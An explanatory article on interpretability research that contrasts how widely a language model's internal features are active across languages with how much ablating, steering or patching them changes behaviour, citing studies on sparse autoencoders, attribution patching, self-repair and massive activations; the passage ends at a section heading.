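# How widely a model feature is shared, and how much intervening on it changes behaviour

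## What counts as a shared feature and what counts as an effect

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by looking inside it. Much of this work involves finding features, which are directions in the network's internal activations that represent something in the input or output, such as the past tense, a person's gender or the start of a translation. Researchers often find the same feature active in several languages, in several datasets, or in both text and images. To find out whether these widely shared features also matter most to the network's behaviour, they have to measure separately how widely a feature is active and how much the output changes when they intervene on it.

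*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on plural nouns in many languages. The feature is in Llama-3-8B, a language model that Meta trained mostly on English text. A model that continues the phrase "The parents near the cars" has to choose between "were" and "was", and French, German and Turkish pose the same kind of choice. If a researcher deletes the plural feature just before the model chooses, the preference for the plural verb may vanish in all four languages, in English only, or in none of them if the model has other ways to keep track of number. We can't tell which will happen from the fact that the feature is active in all four. *On the Similarity of Circuits Across Languages* describes a similar direction in Google's Gemma 2B, which marks the number of the subject in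 both English and Spanish. Intervening on that direction flipped the model's Spanish predictions, an effect that could not be inferred from its presence in both languages.

### Neurons, features and probes

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. At any layer, it equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers, and whatever a layer adds stays unless a later layer removes it. An experimenter who changes the residual stream at layer 10 therefore changes the input to every later layer.

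The simplest unit to study is the neuron, which Brinkmann and colleagues define as a single coordinate of such a vector. Neurons rarely match single concepts. They cite earlier work in which one neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In the residual stream, one could rotate the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no structural reason to expect any particular coordinate to be meaningful.

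Researchers therefore train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual-stream vector, $b$ is a constant, $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active on this token. The error term $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of $x$ that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Nearly all the $f_i$ are zero on any one token. The autoencoders in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) have dictionaries of 8,192 to 12,288 features, of which at most 128 are active at once.

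The error term matters in multilingual work because its size varies by language. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their autoencoders on mainly English text, then measured how well the model predicted text when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. French scored 0.93 and Chinese 0.81, where 1 means no loss of performance and 0 means performance as bad as with the activations wiped out. The dictionary presumably misses some of what the model represents in Chinese, so any count of shared features leaves that part out.

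A probe is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, that researchers train to read a property such as "contains a plural noun" from the model's activations. An accurate probe shows that a linear classifier can recover the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) gives this caution about its own probes.

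### Measuring how widely a feature is shared

The plainest measure is firing frequency, the share of samples on which a feature is active. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, compute it per sentence. They average the feature's activation over all tokens of a sentence, giving $F_{ij}$ for sentence $i$ and feature $j$, and count the sentences in which the average is above zero:

$$\rho_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[F_{ij} > 0]$$

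A feature active in 90 of 100 French sentences has a frequency of 0.9. Frequency depends heavily on the unit counted. If every sentence has twenty tokens, a feature that fires only on the full stop at the end of each one has a frequency of 1.0 per sentence and 0.05 per token. Frequencies are also more informative when compared. In *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), a study of informal language, one feature was active on 59.9% of English slang uses and 7.8% of literal uses, and this gap marks it as a slang feature.

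To turn frequency into a measure of sharing, researchers set a threshold and count the contexts in which a feature passes it. If the plural feature passes in French, German and Turkish but not in English, its count is three out of four. The rules differ between studies. *A Universal Vibe?* calls a feature "cross-linguistic" only if it ranks among the 100 most discriminative in each of its three languages. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looks for features that recur in four combinations of prompt, source and target language, and its first filter keeps only features active in more than 60% of the examples. Brinkmann and colleagues count the languages in which a feature is among the 32 with the largest estimated influence on a probe. Because their count depends on a causal estimate, it does not measure prevalence alone.

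Other measures compare two contexts as wholes. Jaccard similarity, also known as intersection over union, takes the set $A$ of features active in one context and the set $B$ active in the other:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If an English sentence activates features 1, 2, 3 and 4 and its French translation activates 3, 4, 5 and 6, they share two of six features, so $J$ is 0.33. Bogdanov and Huang also report a "shared fraction", which divides the number of shared features by the number that the autoencoder allows to be active. With a limit of four, the same pair of sentences scores 0.5. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that translations of the same text share more active features as the text gets longer. In paired English and French paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped more than the first, while in unrelated texts the reverse was true. They take this as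 a sign that the model builds a fuller representation of meaning as it processes more text, but they present the result as preliminary. Anyone comparing overlap scores between studies should at least check that the samples were of similar length.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does without individual features. Researchers stack the activations for each language into a matrix, with one row per problem and the same problem in the same row of both matrices. After subtracting each column's mean, they compute

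$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1 and is high when problems that lie close together in one language also lie close together in the other. Suppose three problems activate only feature 7 in English, at strengths 1, 2 and 3, and only feature 9 in French, at the same strengths. CKA is then exactly 1, while the Jaccard similarity is 0. The two languages arrange the problems identically and have no feature in common.

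Finally, researchers can train a probe in one context and test it in another. Suppose a probe trained only on English to detect plural nouns reaches 95% accuracy on new English text and 90% on Spanish text, where guessing would give 50%. The model must then encode grammatical number in much the same direction for both languages. If accuracy on Spanish falls to 50%, the model may still encode number in Spanish, but in a different direction. Like CKA, probe transfer describes the activations but doesn't show what later layers do with them.

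### Intervening on a feature

To measure an effect, an experimenter has to change something and watch the output. Ablation removes a feature. For zero ablation, the experimenter runs the model up to the chosen layer, passes the residual-stream vector through the autoencoder, sets $f_i$ to zero, reassembles the vector with the error term included, and lets the remaining layers run. All the other terms cancel, so the operation comes down to

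$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,v_i$$

Not everyone keeps the error term. The ablation formula that Tumurchuluun and colleagues give encodes the activation, masks one feature and decodes the rest. Written this way, the intervention also discards everything that the autoencoder failed to reproduce, and the measured change is due to the feature alone only if the baseline run goes through the autoencoder too. Wong and colleagues use a stronger variant, directional ablation, which removes all of the vector's extent along the feature's direction:

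$$x' = x - \hat{d}\,\hat{d}^\top x$$

Here $\hat{d}$ is the feature's direction scaled to length one. Removing the component along $\hat{d}$ also removes what other features contribute along that direction, and it can change activations at tokens where the feature was inactive.

Zero is a somewhat arbitrary replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component of the model. Mean ablation instead sets the feature to its average over some reference data. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which ablates attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens), explains that zero ablation removes both a component's average output and the variation around it, while mean ablation removes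 only the variation.

The choice between zero and mean ablation is especially important for widely active features. If a feature's activation is near 5 on every token in every language, zero ablation shifts every residual-stream vector by about five units, while mean ablation changes almost nothing. The same feature can therefore seem important under one method and unimportant under the other. But in image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zero ablation did significantly less damage than mean ablation.

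Steering strengthens a feature instead of removing it. The experimenter can add a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream, $x' = x + \alpha v_i$, clamp $f_i$ at a chosen value, or multiply $f_i$, as Nguyen and colleagues do when they double it. Doubling leaves an inactive feature at zero, whereas adding or clamping switches it on. Steering and ablation results for the same feature can differ without contradiction because ablation tests what the feature contributes on a given input, while steering tests what its direction can cause. Brinkmann and colleagues report that steering usually required clamping features beyond any value seen in ordinary text, and that extreme values often made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

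Activation patching avoids unnatural values, at least for each activation taken singly, because it borrows them from another input. The experimenter picks two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The dog", which calls for "barks", and "The dogs", which calls for "bark". After recording the activation $a$ of some component on the first prompt and $a'$ on the second, the experimenter runs the first prompt again with $a'$ in place of $a$. The effect is the change in a score $M$, for instance the log-probability of "barks" minus that of "bark":

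$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a), \qquad \delta = a' - a$$

This takes one extra run of the model for every component, and a dictionary has thousands of features. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate from the gradient, the slope of the score with respect to each activation:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

According to *AtP* (2024), two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component on a pair of prompts.

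The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line. Take a toy score $M(a) = a^2$ and move $a$ from 1 to 3. The true change is 8, but the slope at 1 is 2 and the step is 2, so the estimate is 4. The difference comes from curvature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in real models to curvature in the network downstream of the patch, which was 2 to 66 times as large as at the patched component itself. How much this distorts a ranking varies. For connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relation between estimated and true effects ($R^2$ of 0.27), with the estimates about twice the true size. For SAE features, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) found the estimates generally quite good but sometimes too small, and averaging the gradient over several points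 between $a$ and $a'$ improved them considerably. Brinkmann and colleagues use this averaged version. In a test on GPT-2 in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total error. A feature with a top attribution score is a good candidate for a direct intervention, which is still needed to confirm its effect.

### What the effect is an effect on

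An intervention has no size until someone decides what to score, and studies of shared features use four kinds of outcome. Some score the accuracy of a probe that reads the altered activations. Some score next-token probabilities, either as the margin between a right and a wrong word or as the KL divergence between the whole distributions before and after:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

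Others score accuracy or quality on a task, such as translation, and others examine the text that the model goes on to generate.

These outcomes differ in sensitivity. If an ablation lowers the probability of the right word from 0.9 to 0.8 and raises that of the only alternative from 0.1 to 0.2, the KL divergence is about 0.04, but the model still picks the right word, so task accuracy doesn't change. Probe accuracy is the least direct measure of behaviour, because researchers add the probe and the model doesn't use it to generate text. Brinkmann and colleagues observed anecdotally that some features with a strong effect on a probe had no comparable effect on the text the model generated.

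### Three meanings of "shared"

Researchers who call a feature "shared" or "language-agnostic" may mean different things. They can mean that the feature is active in many contexts. Wong and colleagues use "language-agnostic" this way, for features that fire consistently even on strings of random tokens, and they discard these features to find the ones that mark a particular language. Researchers can also mean that the feature is causally relevant in many contexts. Brinkmann and colleagues use "multilingual" in nearly this sense, requiring that the feature be among the most influential on the probes in at least two languages. Or they can mean that the feature's effect is similar across contexts. Tumurchuluun and colleagues call stereotype features "language-agnostic" when the effect of ablating them varies little across languages relative to its average size.

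The invented example below separates the three. It gives the change in task accuracy, in percentage points, after zero ablation of each feature.

| Feature | Active in | English | French | Russian | Chinese | Average size of change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 languages | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| B | 4 of 4 languages | −20 | −3 | +12 | −9 | 11 | 11.6 |
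| C | 2 of 4 languages | −15 | −14 | 0 | 0 | 7.25 | 7.3 |

Feature A is active everywhere, but its effect is very stable only because it is so small. Tumurchuluun and colleagues warn of this case and read their stability scores alongside the raw effects. Ablating Feature B changes performance in every language, but it hurts in three and helps in Russian. Averaging the signed changes gives a loss of 5 points, which hides both the 20-point loss and the 12-point gain.

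Feature C is active in only two of the four languages, English and French. Setting it to zero there does more damage than setting B to zero does on average, and almost the same amount in both languages. Its effect is therefore stable across English and French, but not across all four languages, since setting a feature to zero where it is already zero changes nothing. B has the larger average effect over all four languages, but C has the larger one if each average covers only the languages in which that feature is active.

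Features that are equally shared, by a count of the settings in which they are active, can affect behaviour differently. Nguyen and colleagues intervened on features of Gemma 2 that were active in all four of their translation settings, and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality. Doubling feature 5717 in layer 10 raised the score in every setting, by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and ablating it lowered the score in every setting. Doubling feature 3704 in layer 7 changed the score by at most about a third of a point in any setting. Ablating feature 348 in layer 25 lowered the score by 8.7 to 12.1 points in three settings and raised it by 3.0 in the fourth, Chinese into English with a Chinese prompt.

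## Why a widely active feature need not have a large effect

Simple arithmetic explains part of why equally widespread features can differ so much in their effects. Suppose a researcher zero-ablates one feature throughout a corpus and measures how much the model's loss rises. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it, in units called nats. Where the feature is inactive, zero ablation subtracts nothing. The average effect over the corpus is therefore

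$$\bar{E} = p \cdot E_{\text{active}}$$

where $p$ is the share of tokens on which the feature is active and $E_{\text{active}}$ is the average rise in loss on those tokens. A feature that is active on 60% of tokens and worth 0.01 nats on each has an average effect of 0.006 nats. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens and worth 2 nats on each has an average effect of 0.02 nats. Removing the common feature lowers the probability of the right token by about 1% where it fires, while removing the rare one divides that probability by more than seven. The rare feature comes out over three times as important on average, even though it fires sixty times less often.

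If two features have the same $E_{\text{active}}$, the more frequent one still has the larger average effect, which is why some studies compare shared features with control features that fire equally often. But the formula does not make $E_{\text{active}}$ depend on $p$. The average effect $\bar{E}$ measures how much the model's overall performance depends on a feature, but predicting what ablation will do to a particular Turkish sentence requires the effect on sentences like that one.

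The formula can miss some of a feature's effect in a transformer if it is applied per token, because attention carries information to later tokens. Ablating a feature on the first word of a sentence can change the prediction ten words later, on a token where the feature was never active. Counting whole prompts instead of tokens includes these effects. $p$ is then the share of prompts in which the feature fires, and $E_{\text{active}}$ is the average effect on those prompts. In both cases, $E_{\text{active}}$ is a signed average, so harmful and helpful effects can cancel.

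Mean ablation replaces a feature's activation with its average, so it leaves a constant feature unchanged, even if zero ablation of that feature would do a lot of damage. But it changes a rare feature on every token. If a feature fires on 1% of tokens with a strength of 10, its average is 0.1, so mean ablation subtracts 9.9 where the feature fires and adds 0.1 on the other 99% of tokens. Steering can act anywhere, including in a language where the feature never fires by itself, so low prevalence doesn't limit how large the effect of steering can be. High prevalence doesn't guarantee a large effect either, since some features mainly represent what is in the input and have little influence on the output.

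### What activation data cannot settle

The accounting leaves $E_{\text{active}}$ to be found. A researcher might hope to infer it by watching the model on ordinary text, without intervening. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that this is impossible in general. Their target is the approximate effect of a specified intervention, which they call its attribution:

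$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

Here $H$ contains the residual-stream vectors at every position after the first in a prompt, $F(H)$ is the log-probability of the correct answer, and $\Delta(H)$ is the intervention's edit, such as subtracting a feature. The expectation is an average over prompts, and the term inside the expectation is the gradient estimate that attribution patching uses for each prompt.

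A two-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose a researcher has seen only two prompts, with activations $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ and outputs 0 and 1. The models $F(x) = x_1$ and $F(x) = x_1 + 10x_2$ both fit these observations. Because the second coordinate is zero on both prompts, every statistic the researcher can compute from the activations and outputs is the same for both models. But if the researcher adds 0.5 to the second coordinate, the first model's output doesn't change and the second's rises by 5. Replacing the 10 with another number can make this effect any size, positive or negative.

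The same construction works in high dimensions whenever part of the average edit lies outside the directions in which the observed activations differ. This was nearly always true in the experiments of Guo and colleagues. They compared prompts only within groups that had the same task, answer and length. No group had more than eleven prompts, so the observed differences covered at most ten directions, while the models' residual streams have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions at each position. In the median case, over 99.9% of a steering edit lay outside those ten or fewer directions.

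This result applies to prevalence because researchers compute it from activations alone, although Guo and colleagues tested other scores, such as correlations and regression coefficients. The theorem shows that a feature's prevalence can't establish the size of its effect, or even the sign. It doesn't show that widely active features have small effects. The proof allows the model to behave arbitrarily in directions that no prompt explored, whereas a real transformer is a particular function shaped by training, so widely active features may still tend to have large effects in trained networks. That would be an empirical regularity, which researchers could discover only by intervening, or at least by computing gradients from the model's weights.

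### How a regression misjudges an intervention

To compare observation with intervention on the same scale, Guo and colleagues turn an association into a prediction. They fit a linear regression of the output on the feature's activation at the last token of the prompt, and multiply the slope by the average amount that the intervention changes this activation. They call the regression a probe, although it predicts the model's output and not a property of the input. Its prediction, $\rho(\Delta)$, differs from the attribution by exactly three terms:

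$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = s + c - e$$

Write $\bar{u}$ for the average edit, $\gamma$ for the average gradient and $\beta_\star$ for the slope of a regression of the output on all the activations. Let $v$ be the change in the whole set of activations that typically goes with the change that the edit makes in the probe's reading. Then

$$s = v^\top(\beta_\star - \gamma), \qquad c = (v - \bar{u})^\top\gamma, \qquad e = \mathbb{E}\left[(\Delta(H) - \bar{u})^\top(\nabla F(H) - \gamma)\right]$$

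Guo and colleagues give a small example of each term, in which the other two are zero.

| Term | Activations | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual, $s$ | −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted-variable term, $c$ | Two coordinates that are always equal | The second coordinate | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance, $e$ | 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | Set to zero | −0.5 | −1 |

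The Stein residual comes from curvature. A straight line through the two observed points of $x^3$ has slope 1, but the curve has slope 3 at both points. The regression measures how the output differs between prompts, while the effect of a small intervention depends on the function's slope at each prompt.

The omitted-variable term is probably the most familiar problem because it is a form of confounding. In the example, the two coordinates always move together, and the model uses only the second. A regression on the first still shows a perfect relationship, but intervening on it does nothing. Similarly, intervening on a feature that fires on plural nouns in twenty languages could have no effect if another feature always fires alongside it and later layers use only the other one.

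The edit-gradient covariance is nonzero when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together across prompts. Steering adds the same amount on every prompt, so the term is zero. Zero ablation removes the feature's entire activation, so the size of its edit varies. In the last row, the model is insensitive to the feature when its activation is 0 and sensitive when it is 2. Multiplying the average activation by the average sensitivity gives a reduction of 0.5, but averaging the product over the two prompts gives 1. Setting the activation to zero actually lowers the output by 1 on one prompt and by 0 on the other, an average of 0.5. The probe therefore gives the correct effect for full ablation here, while the attribution overestimates it because it extends the slope at 2 in a straight line down to 0.

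Rare firing enlarges the covariance. Let $z$ be the feature's activation at one position and $\Gamma$ the model's sensitivity to it there. The attribution of a zero ablation splits into a part $M = -\mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[\Gamma]$, which uses only averages, and a part $C = -\mathrm{cov}(z,\Gamma)$. If both averages are nonzero, the ratio of the parts is

$$\frac{|C|}{|M|} = |r| \cdot \mathrm{CV}(z) \cdot \mathrm{CV}(\Gamma)$$

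where $r$ is the correlation between activation and sensitivity, and CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean. For a feature that has the same strength whenever it fires, $\mathrm{CV}(z) = \sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. This is about 0.8 if the feature fires 60% of the time and about 10 if it fires 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 and a CV of 1 for the sensitivity, the covariance is 0.4 times as large as the averages part for the common feature, and 5 times as large for the rare one. A rare feature can therefore matter a great deal by firing exactly where the model is sensitive to it, and an account based on average activation will miss this.

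In the four models that Guo and colleagues studied, the covariance was larger than the averages part for 17% to 52% of the feature-task pairs, depending on the model. Including the covariance reversed the sign of the estimated effect in 4% to 26% of pairs. But it was a minor source of the probe's mistakes, making up only 2% to 11% of the summed sizes of all the terms. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term made up the rest.

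### Tests on single features

A feature can rank highly in an observational analysis yet have little effect when ablated. Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Guo and colleagues ranked features for this kind of question with FDFI, a statistical method that scores how much each feature helps to predict the output while allowing for correlations between features. Zero-ablating the top-ranked feature changed the probability only to 0.353. Zero-ablating the feature ranked 23rd of the 39 that the method selected raised it to 0.403, even though the edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both changes closely.

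The example illustrates the point but isn't much evidence by itself. Guo and colleagues chose it after their main analysis, using a rule that required the gradient-based selection to do better, and only this case qualified. The effects were also modest. On a similar question about Lebanon, one of the two ablations left the probability of "Arabic" at 0.448 and the other raised it to 0.462. Neither ablation changed the model's top answer on any of the example's three prompts.

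The main tests are broader, covering four models (GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) and eleven tasks, including recalling capitals and birthplaces, finding antonyms and doing simple arithmetic. Each model was tested with one sparse autoencoder at one layer. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to select features and kept 1,755 others for evaluation. In the single-feature ablations, they removed one feature at a time on up to 200 evaluation prompts per task and checked whether each method had predicted the direction in which the answer's log-probability moved.

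| Model | Prompt-feature combinations | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,795 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10,727 | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29,180 | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,782 | 97% | 35% |

The probe's scores look worse than a coin toss because Guo and colleagues counted only ablations that had some effect, and counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive there, no matter how active the feature was earlier in the prompt. A probe that averages over all positions mostly avoids this problem. In a later analysis, such probes still differed from the attribution in sign in 16% to 54% of cases, and still overstated the size.

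Steering gave similar results. For small steps, the attribution matched the measured effect almost perfectly in all 380 cases, while the probe's slope was typically 130 to 400 times too large. Guo and colleagues also tested which method would identify the feature with the strongest response to steering, in 28 combinations of model and task. With steps as large as the feature's maximum natural activation, the attribution ranked that feature first in 16 combinations. FDFI did so in 3, about as many as expected from random choice.

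These results hold for first-order effects, which are small enough for a straight line to approximate. When the steering step grew to five times the feature's maximum activation, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for most of the features FDFI selected. Summing first-order effects can also fail for groups of features. On an Italian version of the language question, the summed predictions for two sets of ten features were positive, but ablating either set lowered the probability of the right answer. All eleven tasks have short, fixed answers, and the experiments measure the probability of the correct one without having the model write freely. A feature that shapes the style or language of a whole paragraph could behave differently.

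### When other components compensate

Ablating a component tests its effect directly instead of inferring it from activations. But the result can understate the component's contribution if later parts of the model make up for the loss, which is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair by comparing the direct and total effects of individual attention heads. A head's direct effect is how much its output raises the logit of the correct next token (the model's raw score for it, before conversion to a probability) without passing through any later component. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when the head's output is replaced with its output on unrelated text and the rest of the model runs as usual. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

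Rushing and Nanda found self-repair of many later-layer heads in several model families, on text from the models' training data. The self-repair was usually incomplete, so ablating these heads still did some damage. It also varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens, the compensation was larger than the head's original contribution, and ablating the head improved the model's prediction.

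Some of this compensation comes from a normalisation step. Before a transformer converts its final residual stream into logits, it divides the vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything else in the vector. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the smaller divisor scales everything up by 2%. Rescaling the original logit adds 0.30, and removing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts 0.51, so the measured drop is 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as rough. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zero ablation shrank the divisor every time. Mean ablation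 did so 99% of the time, and replacing the head's output with unrelated activations did so 91% of the time.

Self-repair can also come from later components that normally counteract the head. Suppose the head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3, although the head's direct effect was 1. Researchers first observed self-repair in GPT-2 Small, on sentences that mention two people and should end with one of their names. Certain heads copy the right name into the prediction. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair that follows their removal to two later heads that normally push down names the model is already predicting.

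Whether self-repair makes an ablation wrong is debatable. A small drop in the logit correctly measures the effect of removing the head, but it is misleading as a measure of what the head was doing while it was present. Rushing and Nanda argue that rankings often survive, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that even a large proportional error leaves them on top. The ranking of components near the cutoff is less reliable.

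Rushing and Nanda studied attention heads, and repair of SAE features may differ, although the normalisation effect should apply to anything whose removal reduces the residual stream's norm. They didn't test whether widely used components are repaired more than specialised ones, and one of their informal observations suggests they may be repaired less. Heads that do basic jobs on all kinds of text, such as attending to the previous token, didn't seem to be repaired. Rushing and Nanda suggest that other heads may not need to be able to take over a job that the same head always does.

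### When removal breaks a cancellation

Ablation can also overstate a feature's importance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several autoencoders on the same model with different random seeds, and ranked features by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero. They then checked whether the top features from one run had a close match in another. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, on average between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 features had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. One would instead expect features that matter to the model to turn up in every run.

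Delisle and Tan trace this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few tokens. These values help to make many attention heads attend to those tokens by default. They also dominate the variance of the activations. In the middle layers of the ten models, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. An autoencoder must reproduce this direction accurately to score well, but its training objective doesn't determine how. It can use one feature that points along the direction, or several that point mostly elsewhere and whose components in other directions cancel.

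A construction in their paper shows why this inflates ablation effects. Let $v$ be the dominant direction and $u$ a direction at right angles to it, and suppose the signal to reproduce is $a v$. The autoencoder has two features,

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

and activates each with strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$. The parts along $u$ cancel and the sum is exactly $a v$. Take $a = 10$ and $\cos\theta = 0.1$, so that both features are nearly at right angles to the signal. Each then has an activation of 50. If a researcher removes both, the squared error is 100, the whole of the original signal. If the researcher removes only one, the squared error is 2,500, of which 2,475 lies along $u$, a direction in which the original activation had no component at all. The model now receives a large and unnatural input, and its loss rises. A different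 training run could have used some other direction in place of $u$, so the two features needn't appear again.

The evidence that this happens in real models is fairly strong. Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each of the 50 top-ranked features that lay outside the dominant direction. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two of the Pythia models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. They also measured cancellation directly. They added up the squared lengths of the features' separate contributions outside the dominant direction, then divided the total by the squared length of the contributions' sum. Random sets of features gave ratios just below 1, which means no cancellation. Features with unusually high alignment to the dominant direction gave ratios of 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B and 457 in Qwen.

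Replacing zero ablation with mean ablation didn't help. In GPT-2, 5.5% of the top 50 features recurred in another run under zero ablation and 4% under mean ablation. A gentler method raised recurrence to 83% by swapping a feature's value for another of its own nonzero values, only where the feature was already active. It reached only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B, so it isn't a general solution.

The problem is concentrated at the top of the ranking. Over all features, importance and recurrence had a weak positive correlation in every model. The problem also varies by model. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred, and the two Llama models fell in between. Nguyen and colleagues ablated translation features from the Gemma 2 family, so this explanation is less likely to account for the large effects they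 found, though it could still apply to individual features.

Massive activations can also distort measures of prevalence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the features that together reconstruct the dominant direction fire almost exclusively on the marker that opens every text. A per-prompt count will therefore show these features as active in every prompt in every language. Ablating them may also have a large effect, but neither result would be evidence about meaning the languages share. Leaving out the first position, as Guo and colleagues do in all their interventions, reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share remains at 99.7%, because massive activations also occur elsewhere in the text.

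Delisle and Tan offer several corrections. The simplest leaves the autoencoder unchanged and drops from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more. This excludes at most 4% of the features, and between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 then recur across runs. In GPT-2, the average effect of the top 50 falls from 0.097 to 0.013 nats, so most of the apparent importance was due to the excluded features. In Gemma-2-9B, it falls only from 0.018 to 0.015. Another correction is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. A third is to penalise the sum of the activations during training. In the example above, the cancelling pair needs a total activation of 100 while a single aligned feature needs 10, so the pair incurs a larger penalty.

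The corrected rankings also did somewhat better in a test of behaviour. Delisle and Tan chose five features from the top 50 of each ranking and tried to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are" by setting those features to the values they had in a sentence with a different subject. Success also required the preference to stay the same when only some other noun in the sentence had changed. With the original ranking, the success rate was zero in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded the features aligned with the dominant direction, it rose to 9%, 32% and 4%. In Gemma-2-2B it was about 64% with either ranking.

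## Removing groups of shared or language-specific units

Well before they had sparse autoencoders, researchers asked whether a unit's pattern of activity predicts how much damage its removal does. Four researchers at DeepMind tested this on image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They gave each unit a selectivity index:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

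Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average activity over all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.5. The index ranges from 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes to 1 for a unit that responds to only one. In an image classifier, a widely shared feature would roughly correspond to a unit with an index of 0.

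The researchers set units to zero one at a time and measured the loss on test images. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset), it was −0.428, so removing less selective units tended to do more damage. In a 50-layer network trained on the larger ImageNet dataset, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Broadly active units therefore tended to matter more in one network, with little or no such tendency in the other two. The selectivity index scores a unit that carries a little information about every class as low as a unit that carries none, but the results were similar when the researchers used mutual information, which does count information about several classes.

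Studies of multilingual language models have often removed units in large groups instead, and some of their results seem to show that shared units matter far more than others.

### Neurons that are active in every language

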